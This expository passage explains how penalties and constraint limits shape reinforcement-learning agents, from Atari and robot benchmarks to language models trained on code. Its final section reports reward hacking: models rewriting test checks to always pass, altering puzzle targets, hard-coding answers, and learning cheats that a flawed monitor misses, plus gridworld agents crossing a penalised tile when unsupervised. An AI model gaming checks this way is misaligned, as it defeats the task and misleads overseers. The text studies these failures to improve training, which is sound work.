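Saunders and colleagues measured how much their Pong agent still needed its Blocker. They counted how often it attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game, and varied whether it was still learning and whether it picked actions at random according to their probabilities or always took the most likely one:

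| How the agent picked actions | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent behaved more safely once it stopped learning. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it trains on new experience. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving examples of the penalty, gradually forgets it and tries the zone again. For the agent that was still learning, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30 percent. With the Blocker in place, each new attempt led only to a penalty, which reminded the agent to avoid the zone.

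After the initial supervision, agents with a penalty but no Blocker kept causing real catastrophes, and the rate didn't appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was more than an agent could earn in an episode, so too small a penalty can't explain the failures there.

A designer who wants to remove a barrier can start by logging how often the agent runs into it. If the agent still often tries to cross it, the agent isn't ready. If the attempts have stopped, the designer can switch off learning and test a copy of the agent without the barrier in a simulator, where mistakes do no damage.

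Resuming training without the barrier can be unsafe even if the log contains no attempts to get past it. An agent that has never got over the rails of the invented bridge has never received the 14 points for leaping, so it may not try to leap. If the rails are removed while it is still learning, it can discover the bonus through a single exploratory leap. The designer would then have to keep the policy fixed, put the rails back or remove the bonus.

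## Training with large penalties and with limits on violations

A designer can use the limits on a penalty's size to work out which policy would earn the most, but training may not find that policy. The algorithm learns from a limited sample of experience, and even a penalty of the right size can distort what it learns. Many researchers therefore decide how many violations to accept and let the algorithm adjust the penalty until the agent stays within that number.

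### Giving up after one fall

Suppose the penalty for falling off the invented bridge is 100 and the agent has a 1 percent chance of slipping at each step. Crossing earns 4.6 points on average and leaving earns 1, so the agent should cross. Now suppose that it keeps a running estimate of what crossing is worth, moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, and picks whichever option looks better. Even if a long run of successes has raised the estimate to 10, a single fall lowers it to:

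$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -1$$

After one fall, the agent estimates that leaving is better than crossing. It then stops crossing, so it gets no new results to correct that estimate. Because it falls on 4.9 percent of crossings, it gives up after about 20 crossings on average. With a penalty of 10, the agent would give up only after six falls in a row.

Most learning algorithms make the agent explore by sometimes trying an option that looks worse. Two successful crossings would bring the estimate back above 1. But if the agent tries crossing in only 1 percent of episodes, two successes take about 200 episodes, so it spends roughly ten times as long refusing as crossing. Moving the estimate by a hundredth instead of a tenth would keep it above 1 through eight falls in a row, but the agent would learn more slowly.

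*Things to consider when debugging RL*, a guide from the makers of the PyTorch machine learning library, describes the same trap with an action that submits finished work. If submitting leads to failure early in training, the agent may learn never to submit, and then it can't solve the task.

### Penalties that swamp the other rewards

Larger agents use a neural network to predict future reward, and training usually reduces the square of its error. An unexpected penalty of 100 therefore produces a gradient about 100 times as large as an unexpected reward of 1 does. The resulting update can worsen predictions for situations unrelated to the penalty. The squared-speed penalties used to train the Gran Turismo agents caused this kind of instability.

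PyTorch advises keeping rewards between −1 and 1. A designer can do this by dividing every reward by the same number, which preserves the ranking of policies but makes ordinary rewards tiny next to the penalty. Some training code clips rewards instead: it replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. This erases the difference between a small penalty and a huge one, and it does the same to the rewards. On the bridge, with a 1 percent slip, the average returns become:

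| Behaviour | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 10, clipped | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 100, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 9.0 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Leaving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaping | 4 | 1 | −86 | −1 |

Both penalties work without clipping but fail with it, because clipping makes leaving worth as much as a successful crossing, and leaving carries no risk. A designer who didn't know about the clipping might well blame the agent's failure to cross on the size of the penalty.

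The guide also suggests normalising rewards with a running average and standard deviation. This is safer than clipping, but subtracting the average can act like a penalty on each step and make it worthwhile for the agent to crash early.

### Disasters that the agent forgets

The Pong agent that Saunders and colleagues trained seemed to forget a penalty once it no longer received one. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn to predict the return from each action. A DQN trains on a store of recent experience. Once newer experience has replaced the old disasters in the store, the agent no longer trains on any example of the penalty, so even a huge one has no effect.

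Lipton and colleagues built a toy task called Adventure Seeker. A player starts on a hill at a position between 0.25 and 0.75, and at each step moves 0.01 up or down, plus random noise. Its reward at each step is its position, so it earns more near the top. If it goes above 1 or below 0, it falls off and the episode ends. A good policy only needs a threshold above which the player always moves down. The deep Q-network (DQN) quickly found a good policy, but with further training it switched to always moving up, and it kept falling off periodically.

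Intrinsic fear adds a second network that predicts the probability of a disaster within a set number of steps. Whenever a disaster happens, the algorithm saves the states just before it in a danger store, and it saves states from safer stretches in another store. The fear network trains on equal numbers from both, so half its training examples come from just before a disaster, however rare disasters become. The algorithm then multiplies the predicted probability by a constant called the fear factor and subtracts the result from the agent's reward.

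In Adventure Seeker, the network looked 5 steps ahead for danger, and the researchers phased in a fear factor of 40 over 1,000 steps. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Replaying disasters more often to an ordinary DQN did not improve it. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing when the network looked only a short distance ahead. In the bad runs, the network predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The researchers settled on looking 20 steps ahead.

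Lipton and colleagues also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, with a distance of 5 steps and a fear factor of 0.5, counting every lost life as a disaster. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced the number of deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, the score rose but the death rate stayed about the same. They suspect that the agent had found a way of playing in which deaths were worth the points. If so, the penalty was too small to deter it.

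"Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear" proves that, with a perfect fear network and rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward per step drops by at most the fear factor times the fraction of time that the best policy spends in danger. If that fraction is 1 percent, the loss is at most 0.005 per step with the Atari fear factor of 0.5, but could reach 0.4 with the Adventure Seeker fear factor of 40. The guarantee is useful only for tasks in which the best policy spends very little time in danger.

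### A sweep without a sweet spot

If nobody can calculate the right penalty, researchers can try many. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports doing this in SafeLife, a set of test environments based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die according to simple rules. The agent receives a penalty for side effects, meaning damage to patterns unrelated to its task.

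In the first task, the agent had to fill marked squares with living cells, with many fragile patterns in the way. It could achieve a fairly high reward or low side effects, but not both. The overall score was:

$$75 \times \text{reward} + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200 \times \text{side effects}$$

Every agent in the sweep scored below 0, which is the score for doing nothing for 1,000 steps. The weights help explain why, because an agent with a reward of 0.5 that uses the full time gets 37.5 points, and a side-effect measure of 0.19 is enough to cancel them.

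The second task, removing patterns, was easier, and agents often had good overall scores. Below a penalty coefficient of about 0.35, the exact value made little difference. Above it, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to almost nothing because the agents had stopped attempting the task. Safety improved only after performance had fallen, so over some range of coefficients agents did the task badly and still caused side effects. This would be expected if preventing damage required a larger penalty than the one that makes agents stop attempting the task, at least for agents with that level of skill.

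In the third task, the agent only had to reach an exit. It could go through a region of robust yellow patterns or a region of fragile green ones, which it would usually disrupt by walking past them. Larger penalties tended to reduce the damage, but it remained substantial, and no agent reliably learned to take the yellow route. The agents apparently couldn't tell the two kinds of pattern apart, and larger penalties couldn't correct that.

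### Choosing the outcome instead of the penalty

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains constrained reinforcement learning with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer picks the fine and finds out later how often the car crashes. The constrained method lets the designer pick an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the car meets that rate.

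This requires a second signal, called the cost, which the environment reports separately from the reward. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost and d is the cost limit, the problem is:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The usual way to solve it is to turn the limit back into a penalty with an adjustable size:

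$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

The number $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. It acts as a price, because the agent loses $\lambda$ points of reward for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and updates the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

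Here $\alpha$ is a step size. If the limit is 25 collisions per episode and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the penalty per collision rises by 0.15 when the agent has 40 collisions and falls by 0.15 when it has 10. The penalty never falls below 0, so the agent can't gain reward by being safer than the limit requires.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced Safety Gym, argues that a designer usually knows what level of safety is acceptable but can't work out the matching penalty before training. The penalty in the bridge example could be calculated only because the probabilities and returns were given.

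The method still has settings to choose. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on shielding, started the multiplier at 10 or 100 for its comparison agents, with a step size of 0.01 and a maximum of 100. Its cost limit in Seaquest was 1, so under the plain update rule, an agent that causes no violations would lower the multiplier by only 0.01 per update. Going from 100 to 10 would take 9,000 updates, and during that time the agent would be training with a penalty that may be far above the upper limit. Setting a maximum also has a drawback, because an agent that gains more than 100 points per violation from a shortcut will keep using it.

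### Early results that disagreed

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used simulated robots to compare fixed penalties with limits on violations. In one task, a four-legged robot called Ant earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a region narrower than the circle. There were no walls, so only the penalty or limit discouraged it from leaving. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot still violated this restriction heavily. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. A value in between may have worked, but a designer would have had to search for it.

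They also tested a multiplier that followed the update rule above. It usually brought the cost within the limit by the end of training, but the cost often exceeded the limit before then. The Ant robot roughly kept to the limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th round of training. Its cost then jumped, because the multiplier, which had suited a robot that couldn't run, took time to rise. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

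Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates the multiplier from scratch at every update and restricts how much the policy can change. In the simpler tasks, it kept the cost almost exactly at the limit. For most tasks, the cost included a learned prediction of how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon, an idea similar to intrinsic fear.

Two years later, experiments in Safety Gym produced the opposite ranking. Its 18 constrained environments combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty, and the obstacles are rearranged in every episode. Ray and colleagues compared each method with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm that ignored costs in these experiments. CPO earned 78 percent of PPO's return, but its violations above the limit were still 59 percent of PPO's. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, reduced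 those violations to 2.6 percent of PPO's but earned only 24 percent of the return.

That 24 percent may be less of a failure than it looks, since PPO earned much of its return by driving through hazards, and a safe policy might not be able to match that return. But the figures don't show how much of the lost return was unavoidable.

### Recent benchmarks

Newer comparisons show the same tension on harder tasks. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) introduces six environments built from the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only what is on the screen. One of them, Precipice Plunge, resembles the invented bridge. The agent has to reach the bottom of a cave quickly and can either take the stairs or leap, but leaping causes damage that counts as cost. Across the benchmark, PPO-Lagrangian kept to the limits but often earned the least reward, and its multiplier fluctuated. A version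 that adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller did best. The plain rule uses only the accumulated gap between cost and limit, while a PID controller also uses the current gap and how fast it is changing.

This advantage did not carry over to a larger test. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, ran eight methods on eight robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs each. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table shows the share of tasks in which each method was safe, and how often it had the highest reward of any safe method:

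| Method | Safe, easiest level | Safe, hardest level | Safe, all levels | Best safe reward, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 25% | 0% | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 88% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 96% | 2 |
| PPO with a PID controller | 100% | 88% | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 83% | 6 |

P3O raises its penalty step by step while the agent exceeds the limit. FOCOPS limits how far each update can move the policy, as CPO does. The fixed penalty did well on the easiest tasks and badly on the hardest. This is a strong reason not to reuse a penalty when a task changes. PPO-Lagrangian adapted but got less reward.

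Ordinary training settings caused some of that loss in reward. PPO restricts how much a single update can change the probability of an action. When the researchers tightened this restriction in a task where a robot pushes a block, the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, more than FOCOPS earned. A designer whose constrained agent seems too cautious therefore has reason to check the learning algorithm before loosening the limit. Better settings may not help agents that learn from camera images. In five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, with or without a limit.

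Small limits on violations also make training difficult. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raised the limit in its tests to 0.5 because PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to perform poorly with smaller ones. Even then, both failed to converge within a million steps in four environments, including two versions of a bridge crossing. In two simpler environments, CPO succeeded, but slowly, and PPO-Lagrangian failed, probably because its multiplier adjusted too slowly. These results come from only three training runs, and the paper was promoting a rival method.

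### Spending the allowance on the shortcut

Even with better algorithms, a limit on violations counts accidents and deliberate shortcuts alike. An agent can therefore use any part of the limit not taken up by accidents to violate the constraint deliberately.

On the invented bridge, suppose that the designer drops the penalty and allows falls in 10 percent of episodes. The skilled agent, which slips 1 percent of the time, falls on 4.9 percent of its crossings. This leaves room for leaping. If it leaps in a fraction x of episodes and tries to cross in the rest, it reaches the limit when:

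$$x + 0.049\,(1 - x) = 0.10$$

The solution is about 0.054, so the best policy under the limit leaps in about 5 percent of episodes. This raises its average return from 9.51 to 9.75.

The clumsy agent, which slips 20 percent of the time, behaves worse: it leaps in 10 percent of episodes, leaves in the other 90 percent and never tries to cross. Compared with leaving, a leap gains 13 points for one fall. Trying to cross gains 2.28 points on average and leads to a fall 67 percent of the time, or 3.4 points per fall. The agent therefore uses its whole allowance of falls on leaping.

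| Falls allowed | Skilled agent | Clumsy agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Always leaves | Always leaves |
| 2% | Crosses in 41%, leaves in 59% | Leaps in 2%, leaves in 98% |
| 4.9% | Always crosses | Leaps in 4.9%, leaves in 95.1% |
| 10% | Crosses in 94.6%, leaps in 5.4% | Leaps in 10%, leaves in 90% |

Only one limit in the table makes the skilled agent behave exactly as intended, and it equals the accident rate of an honest attempt. That limit becomes too loose as the agent improves. If practice reduces the agent's falls from 4.9 to 0.5 percent of crossings, the same limit lets it leap in 4.4 percent of episodes. The designer would have to keep measuring honest attempts and lower the limit to match.

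A limit of zero doesn't solve this, because the measured cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier can rise but not fall. Once the multiplier passes 174, the upper limit for the skilled agent, that agent will not cross.

The adjustable penalty can fail even when the average rate of falls over training stays within the limit. With a 10 percent limit on falls, it settles around 4.7, the lower limit on the penalty, where crossing and leaping are equally good. The best policy always leaps if the penalty is slightly lower and always crosses if it is slightly higher. In a simplified case where the agent switches at once, it would cross for about 18 rounds of training while the penalty slowly fell, then leap for one round and push the penalty back up. A designer who stopped training while the agent was leaping would keep an agent that leaps every time.

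For the skilled agent, a fixed penalty of 10 works better than any of this because it stops the leaping and still leaves crossing worthwhile. For the clumsy agent, the limit at least reduces falls from 100 percent of episodes to 10 percent. A limit is most useful when the designer can't estimate the penalty but can say how much harm is tolerable.

Agents in larger environments also tend to commit as many violations as the limit allows. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that PPO-Lagrangian always ended up at the permitted level of violations in two Safety Gym tasks. In an example from Tomilin and colleagues' robot benchmark, an agent trained without a limit went straight through hazards and reached 33 goals in one episode. An agent trained with a limit went around most of the hazards and reached 31. Neither result shows how many of the remaining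 violations were accidents, because the cost function counts accidents the same as other violations.

Ray and colleagues defend a threshold on the grounds that, beyond some point, making a system safer usually brings no meaningful benefit. That is reasonable for harmless bumps, but not for a shortcut that the designer wants to eliminate, since every use of it defeats the aim. If a detector can distinguish leaps from slips, the designer can give leaps their own cost with a limit close to zero and allow a realistic number of slips. Otherwise, removing the bonus is still the better fix.

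### Constraints with gaps

A limit applies only to violations that the cost measure detects. If the bridge's sensor covers only the first three steps, a skilled agent that always leaps beyond them has a logged fall rate of about 3 percent, below the limit of 10 percent. The multiplier drops to 0, and the agent looks safer to the designer than the limit requires.

Brodeur's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars* describes a project at the games company Ubisoft that trained vehicles to follow a path across rough terrain at a target speed. One of the company's existing reward functions ran to almost 400 lines of code. Brodeur's system replaced hand-tuned weights with a limit on how often each of several yes-or-no conditions, such as being too far from the path, could occur. It adjusted the weights automatically and gave weight to the main reward only once the vehicle was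 meeting these limits.

After a few hours of training, the vehicles turned round and drove off in the wrong direction at the target speed. This met every constraint because the system measured only how far a vehicle was to the left or right of the path, not whether it was moving along it. Brodeur added a constraint that required progress, and after about 20 hours of training the vehicles followed the path. He gives no success rates, so the evidence that the fix worked is his description and the accompanying videos.

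A progress constraint can also discourage refusal. On the bridge, the designer could require the agent to reach the far side in at least 95 percent of episodes. The skilled agent succeeds on 95.1 percent of its attempts, so it would have to try to cross almost every time and could leap in only about 0.1 percent of episodes. But the clumsy agent can't succeed more than 33 percent of the time, so its penalty for missing the target would keep rising. Brodeur warns of the same problem in driving. No vehicle can hold an exact speed, so a constraint set at one exact speed would keep gaining weight until the agent got stuck trying to satisfy it. He used two constraints, one for driving too fast and one for driving too slowly, with thresholds that a vehicle could meet.

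Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that it only moves the problem, since a designer can write a bad cost function as easily as a bad reward function. Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn costs from human feedback, as they can rewards, and conjecture that a rule such as not hitting people should carry over from one task to another. The Ubisoft vehicle example partly supports the critics. Setting the weights automatically saved the designer from tuning them, but the designer still had to notice that a vehicle could satisfy every rule by driving away from its destination.

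## Penalising cheating when training language models

The Ubisoft vehicles met every constraint and still drove in the wrong direction. Language models trained to write code can cheat in a similar way, because an automatic grader usually checks whether a program passes its tests, not whether it solves the problem. Penalties have often worked better against this cheating than against simulated cars scraping along walls.

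### How a model can pass without solving the problem

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, each token is an action, and a whole response is often one episode. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so the model can practise on thousands of problems without a person to grade them. A response typically earns 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails.

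Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same problem. It makes responses that score above the group's average reward more likely, and those that score below it less likely.

Passing the tests is a proxy for solving the problem. A model that has seen the tests can write a program that returns the expected answers to those tests and does nothing else. If the model can also edit the tests, it can replace them with one that always passes.

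Suppose that cheating always earns the point, but a monitor catches it with probability d and the designer then deducts p points. Honest work succeeds with probability q and never incurs the penalty. Cheating earns more on average whenever:

$$q < 1 - dp$$

If p is 0.5 and the monitor catches every cheat, cheating earns 0.5 points. On any problem the model solves less than half the time, that is still more than an honest attempt earns on average. This is the lower limit on the penalty from the bridge example, in the case where honest attempts never trigger it. There is no upper limit here, because a failed attempt loses no points and so the model can't gain by refusing to try.

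The comparison leaves out a third option. The model can attempt the problem honestly and cheat only if the attempt fails. If it can tell when it has failed, it earns $q + (1 - q)(1 - dp)$ on average, which is more than honest work earns on any problem it sometimes fails, unless dp is at least 1. The table assumes perfect detection and, in the last column, a problem that the model solves 60 percent of the time:

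| Penalty | Reward for cheating | Cheating beats honest work if the solve rate is below | Average for trying first, then cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0 | never | 0.60 |

The same penalty can discourage cheating on easy problems and encourage it on hard ones, because GRPO compares each response with the average for its group. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a cheat earns 0.5 after a penalty of 0.5. If five of eight responses solve the problem, two fail and one cheats, the average is 0.69, so the cheat scores below average and becomes less likely. If only one solves it, six fail and one cheats, the average is 0.19 and the cheat becomes more likely.

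### A puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties on a task that makes cheating easy to measure. The model has to combine some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives two files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and one with the function that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned answer passes the returned check. A separate true reward checks the answer against the original puzzle, and a response counts as cheating if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one.

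One puzzle was to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. A model that couldn't find a solution replaced the check with a function that always returned "True". Another changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on worked examples from a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check used as the proxy reward. That check also accepted the examples in which o4-mini had cheated, about 1.2 percent of the total.

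Fine-tuning on the examples was enough to change what several models learned later. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. When the researchers first fine-tuned the other six on the examples, these models still hardly cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but some began to within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, eventually cheated on 96.3 percent of puzzles and solved fewer honestly. Llama 3.1 8B is a similar size, but its cheating rate stayed near zero.

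Khalifa and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this penalised reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the check passes and the answer is correct} \\ 1 - p & \text{if the check passes and the answer is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the check fails} \end{cases}$$

Penalties (p) of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 all kept cheating below 20 percent, and larger penalties worked better. The true reward recovered and kept improving throughout training, so the model hadn't stopped trying to solve the tasks. But even with the largest penalty, a caught cheat scored 0.25 points more than an honest failure. The model could therefore still gain reward by cheating when it couldn't solve a task, which may explain some of the cheating that remained.

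A penalty of 1 would have removed this incentive. Khalifa and colleagues treat it as a more demanding method because it amounts to training on the true reward, which normally requires a reliable check of every answer. In this task, though, a wrong answer can pass only if the model has edited the puzzle or the check. Comparing the returned files with the originals catches every such case, so a penalty of 1 would be as easy to apply as one of 0.5.

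Instructions not to edit the test suppressed cheating faster than penalties did, but the stricter instruction drove the true reward to zero and the milder one left it near 0.40. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero during reinforcement learning and the true reward reached about 0.78, so a designer who can remove such examples may not need a penalty.

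The penalties also reduced cheating on two sets of programming problems that weren't part of the training. On HumanEval, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 0.38 without a penalty to 0.15, and on LeetCodeDataset it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. Most of this cheating was hard-coding the answers to the visible tests, so the effect extended beyond the behaviour that the researchers had penalised. The HumanEval rate was only 0.03 before any of this training, so the penalty eliminated most, but not all, of the increase. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

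### Penalising or discarding flagged responses

A designer can penalise a response that a monitor flags, or discard it so that the model doesn't learn from it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared the two methods in *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark posted on the forum LessWrong. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems and told it the name of the function that would evaluate its program. The model could replace that function by defining another with the same name.

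Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09 percent of responses. In every training run without an intervention, it discovered the loophole, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and then cheated in 79 percent of test responses. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem but also replaced the evaluation function.

With an exact monitor, a penalty reduced cheating to about zero, while discarding flagged responses reduced it to 0.9 percent. Wong and colleagues had expected discarding to eliminate cheating. But the monitor didn't flag correct solutions that also replaced the evaluation function, so the model could keep learning to replace it. A penalty actively discourages cheating, and may therefore discourage similar behaviour too.

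Both penalty methods produced models that were slightly better at programming than those trained without the loophole. Direct comparisons like this of a penalty with a barrier are rare. The result is puzzling because closing the loophole should leave the model with nothing to learn except programming. Wong and colleagues suggest that models trained without the loophole may still waste effort on something like attempted cheating, but they haven't confirmed this.

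They then made the exact monitor worse by flipping some of its labels. With 90 percent accuracy, the penalty left an average of 15 percent cheating, because one of three runs failed. A correct program earned 3 points and proper formatting earned 0.5, while the penalty was 3 points. A caught cheat therefore kept 0.5 points and a missed one earned 3.5, for an average of:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

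Most honest attempts at these difficult problems failed and earned only the 0.5 points for formatting, so cheating still earned more on average. A penalty above 3/0.9, or about 3.3 points, would have made cheating earn less. Wong and colleagues suggest 4 points, which lowers the average for cheating to −0.1, but warn that a larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor flags an honest response.

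The same calculation gives 1.4 points for cheating under a monitor with 70 percent accuracy, so failures should have been more common with that monitor. Yet the run with the 90 percent monitor was the only one in the comparison in which cheating rose above 20 percent despite a penalty. Cheating was rare at first, and it could become common only if the monitor missed enough cheats close together. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a rate of 40 to 60 percent. With only three runs per method, one lucky result can make an inadequate penalty look safe.

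Overall accuracy was also a poor guide to how well a monitor would work. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was about 80 percent accurate during training, but penalties based on it eliminated cheating. Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model used as a judge, was only about 50 percent accurate but caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of the cheating. Its penalties gave some protection, but it flagged so many honest responses that the model being trained learned less programming. Designers comparing monitors should separately measure the share of cheating each one catches and the share of honest responses it wrongly flags.

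Discarding was less reliable than penalties when monitors made mistakes. Cheating rose above 20 percent in four runs with discarding, including two of the three that used the language-model judge. A monitor that flags too much leaves few responses to learn from, so any missed cheats have a large influence on the next update. But when the model did learn to program, discarding led to coding scores 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties did, after Wong and colleagues adjusted for monitor accuracy. When a monitor flags good code by mistake, a penalty teaches the model to avoid such code, while discarding the response teaches it nothing.

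### A monitor with a blind spot

Penalising the responses a monitor flags can also teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied this problem by repeating the Countdown-Code experiment with a flawed monitor. The monitor flagged every response that replaced the check with one that always passed, but never flagged a response that changed the puzzle or deleted only the rule about using each number once.

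Without a penalty, the model usually replaced the whole check. With a penalty, it stopped doing this but deleted the rule in about 26 percent of responses, up from 1.6 percent before reinforcement learning. The size of the penalty made little difference, as expected when the probability of detection is zero. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the penalised model was honest. This comparison is much better evidence than the unclear StarCraft anecdotes that closing one shortcut can lead to another.

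Gradient routing uses the same monitor without changing the reward. Ward and colleagues added two small groups of neurons to each layer of the model and trained only those. Responses that the monitor flagged updated only the first group, while all other responses updated both. Removing the first group after training eliminated most of the cheating.

The resulting model cheated in some way in 1.6 percent of responses. It solved 79.2 percent of puzzles in a version where cheating was impossible, about as many as the best of the other methods. In a control experiment, both groups learned from every response, and removing one group left a cheating rate of about 22 percent. The monitor's flags were therefore necessary, even though they covered only one type of cheating. During training, the model could still earn full reward by replacing the check, so it was under little pressure to discover the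 methods that the monitor missed.

Models often performed the intended task better when trained with penalties than with gradient routing. In one small experiment, a model had to sort a list but could earn reward by copying it unchanged. With gradient routing, it learned to copy every list and never practised sorting. A penalty removed the benefit of some of the copying, so the model got slightly better at sorting. When Ward and colleagues made their monitors miss more of the cheating they were designed to detect, gradient routing still led to less cheating than penalties did, but often to worse performance on the task.

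The penalty also had a weaker effect on other tests when the monitor was flawed. On LeetCode problems with an editable test file, the penalised model cheated in about 39 percent of responses, compared with 63 percent without any intervention and 11.5 percent before reinforcement learning. With gradient routing, the rate was 9.9 percent. The penalised models varied considerably between runs, and these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Khalifa and colleagues, who counted only solutions that passed.

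Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. They also point out that designers can combine the methods, using some monitors to set penalties and others to route learning. It would make sense to reserve penalties for the monitors with the fewest known gaps.

### Language models in the gridworlds

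Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the *AI Safety Gridworlds* tasks into text and tested language models on them. One task was the grid in which the agent loses 30 points for crossing a tile, but only when a supervisor is present. All four large models took the short route across the tile whether or not the supervisor was there.

GPT-5-mini earned an average of 28.1 points, but 13.4 on the hidden measure, which applies the 30-point penalty in every episode that includes a crossing. The difference implies that it crossed without supervision in 49 of 100 episodes. The prompt didn't explain the rules or the rewards, so the model couldn't have known about the penalty before it stepped on the tile. The result therefore isn't evidence that it was taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

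The researchers then trained smaller models on the task, so that the penalty could influence what they learned. A model with 14 billion parameters scored about 40 points on the reward it received and about 25 on the hidden measure. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, minus a deduction for the steps taken. A model that always crossed the tile would also lose an average of 15 points to the penalty, so it would score below 35. The trained model's higher score suggests that it usually avoided the tile when supervised and crossed it otherwise, which is the policy that earns the most reward. The figures are approximate, and the researchers ran out of budget before training had fully converged.

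Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap between the two scores to poor exploration, arguing that the models settle on the short route before they find the safe one. They tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and more detailed credit for individual steps, but none solved the problem. Better exploration is unlikely to close the gap entirely, because the penalty still wouldn't apply when the supervisor is away.

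In another grid, the smaller models learned to end the episode early by walking into the water. They lost 1 point per step, so drowning after two steps lost far fewer points than wandering for 50. The models apparently misidentified the water as the goal. A drowning penalty of more than about 48 points would have made drowning score worse than wandering, but it wouldn't have indicated where the goal was. One of the 14-billion-parameter models learned to reach the goal and scored about 45 points.

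### Why penalties did better here than in driving

Penalties worked best in tasks where detection was exact and honest work never incurred the penalty, even when it contained mistakes. A program can compare two files and find every change, and a model that is learning arithmetic gives many wrong answers but doesn't accidentally rewrite the function that checks them. These conditions are harder to meet in racing, where stewards may disagree about who caused a collision and a car that is learning to brake will hit walls by accident.

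The model also had no reason to refuse the task, because an honest but wrong answer earned either nothing or a small reward for its format. It usually couldn't avoid later penalties by ending its response early, as a car can by crashing, because there was only one reward, at the end. In the gridworld where each step lost the agent a point, the agent again had a reason to end the episode early.

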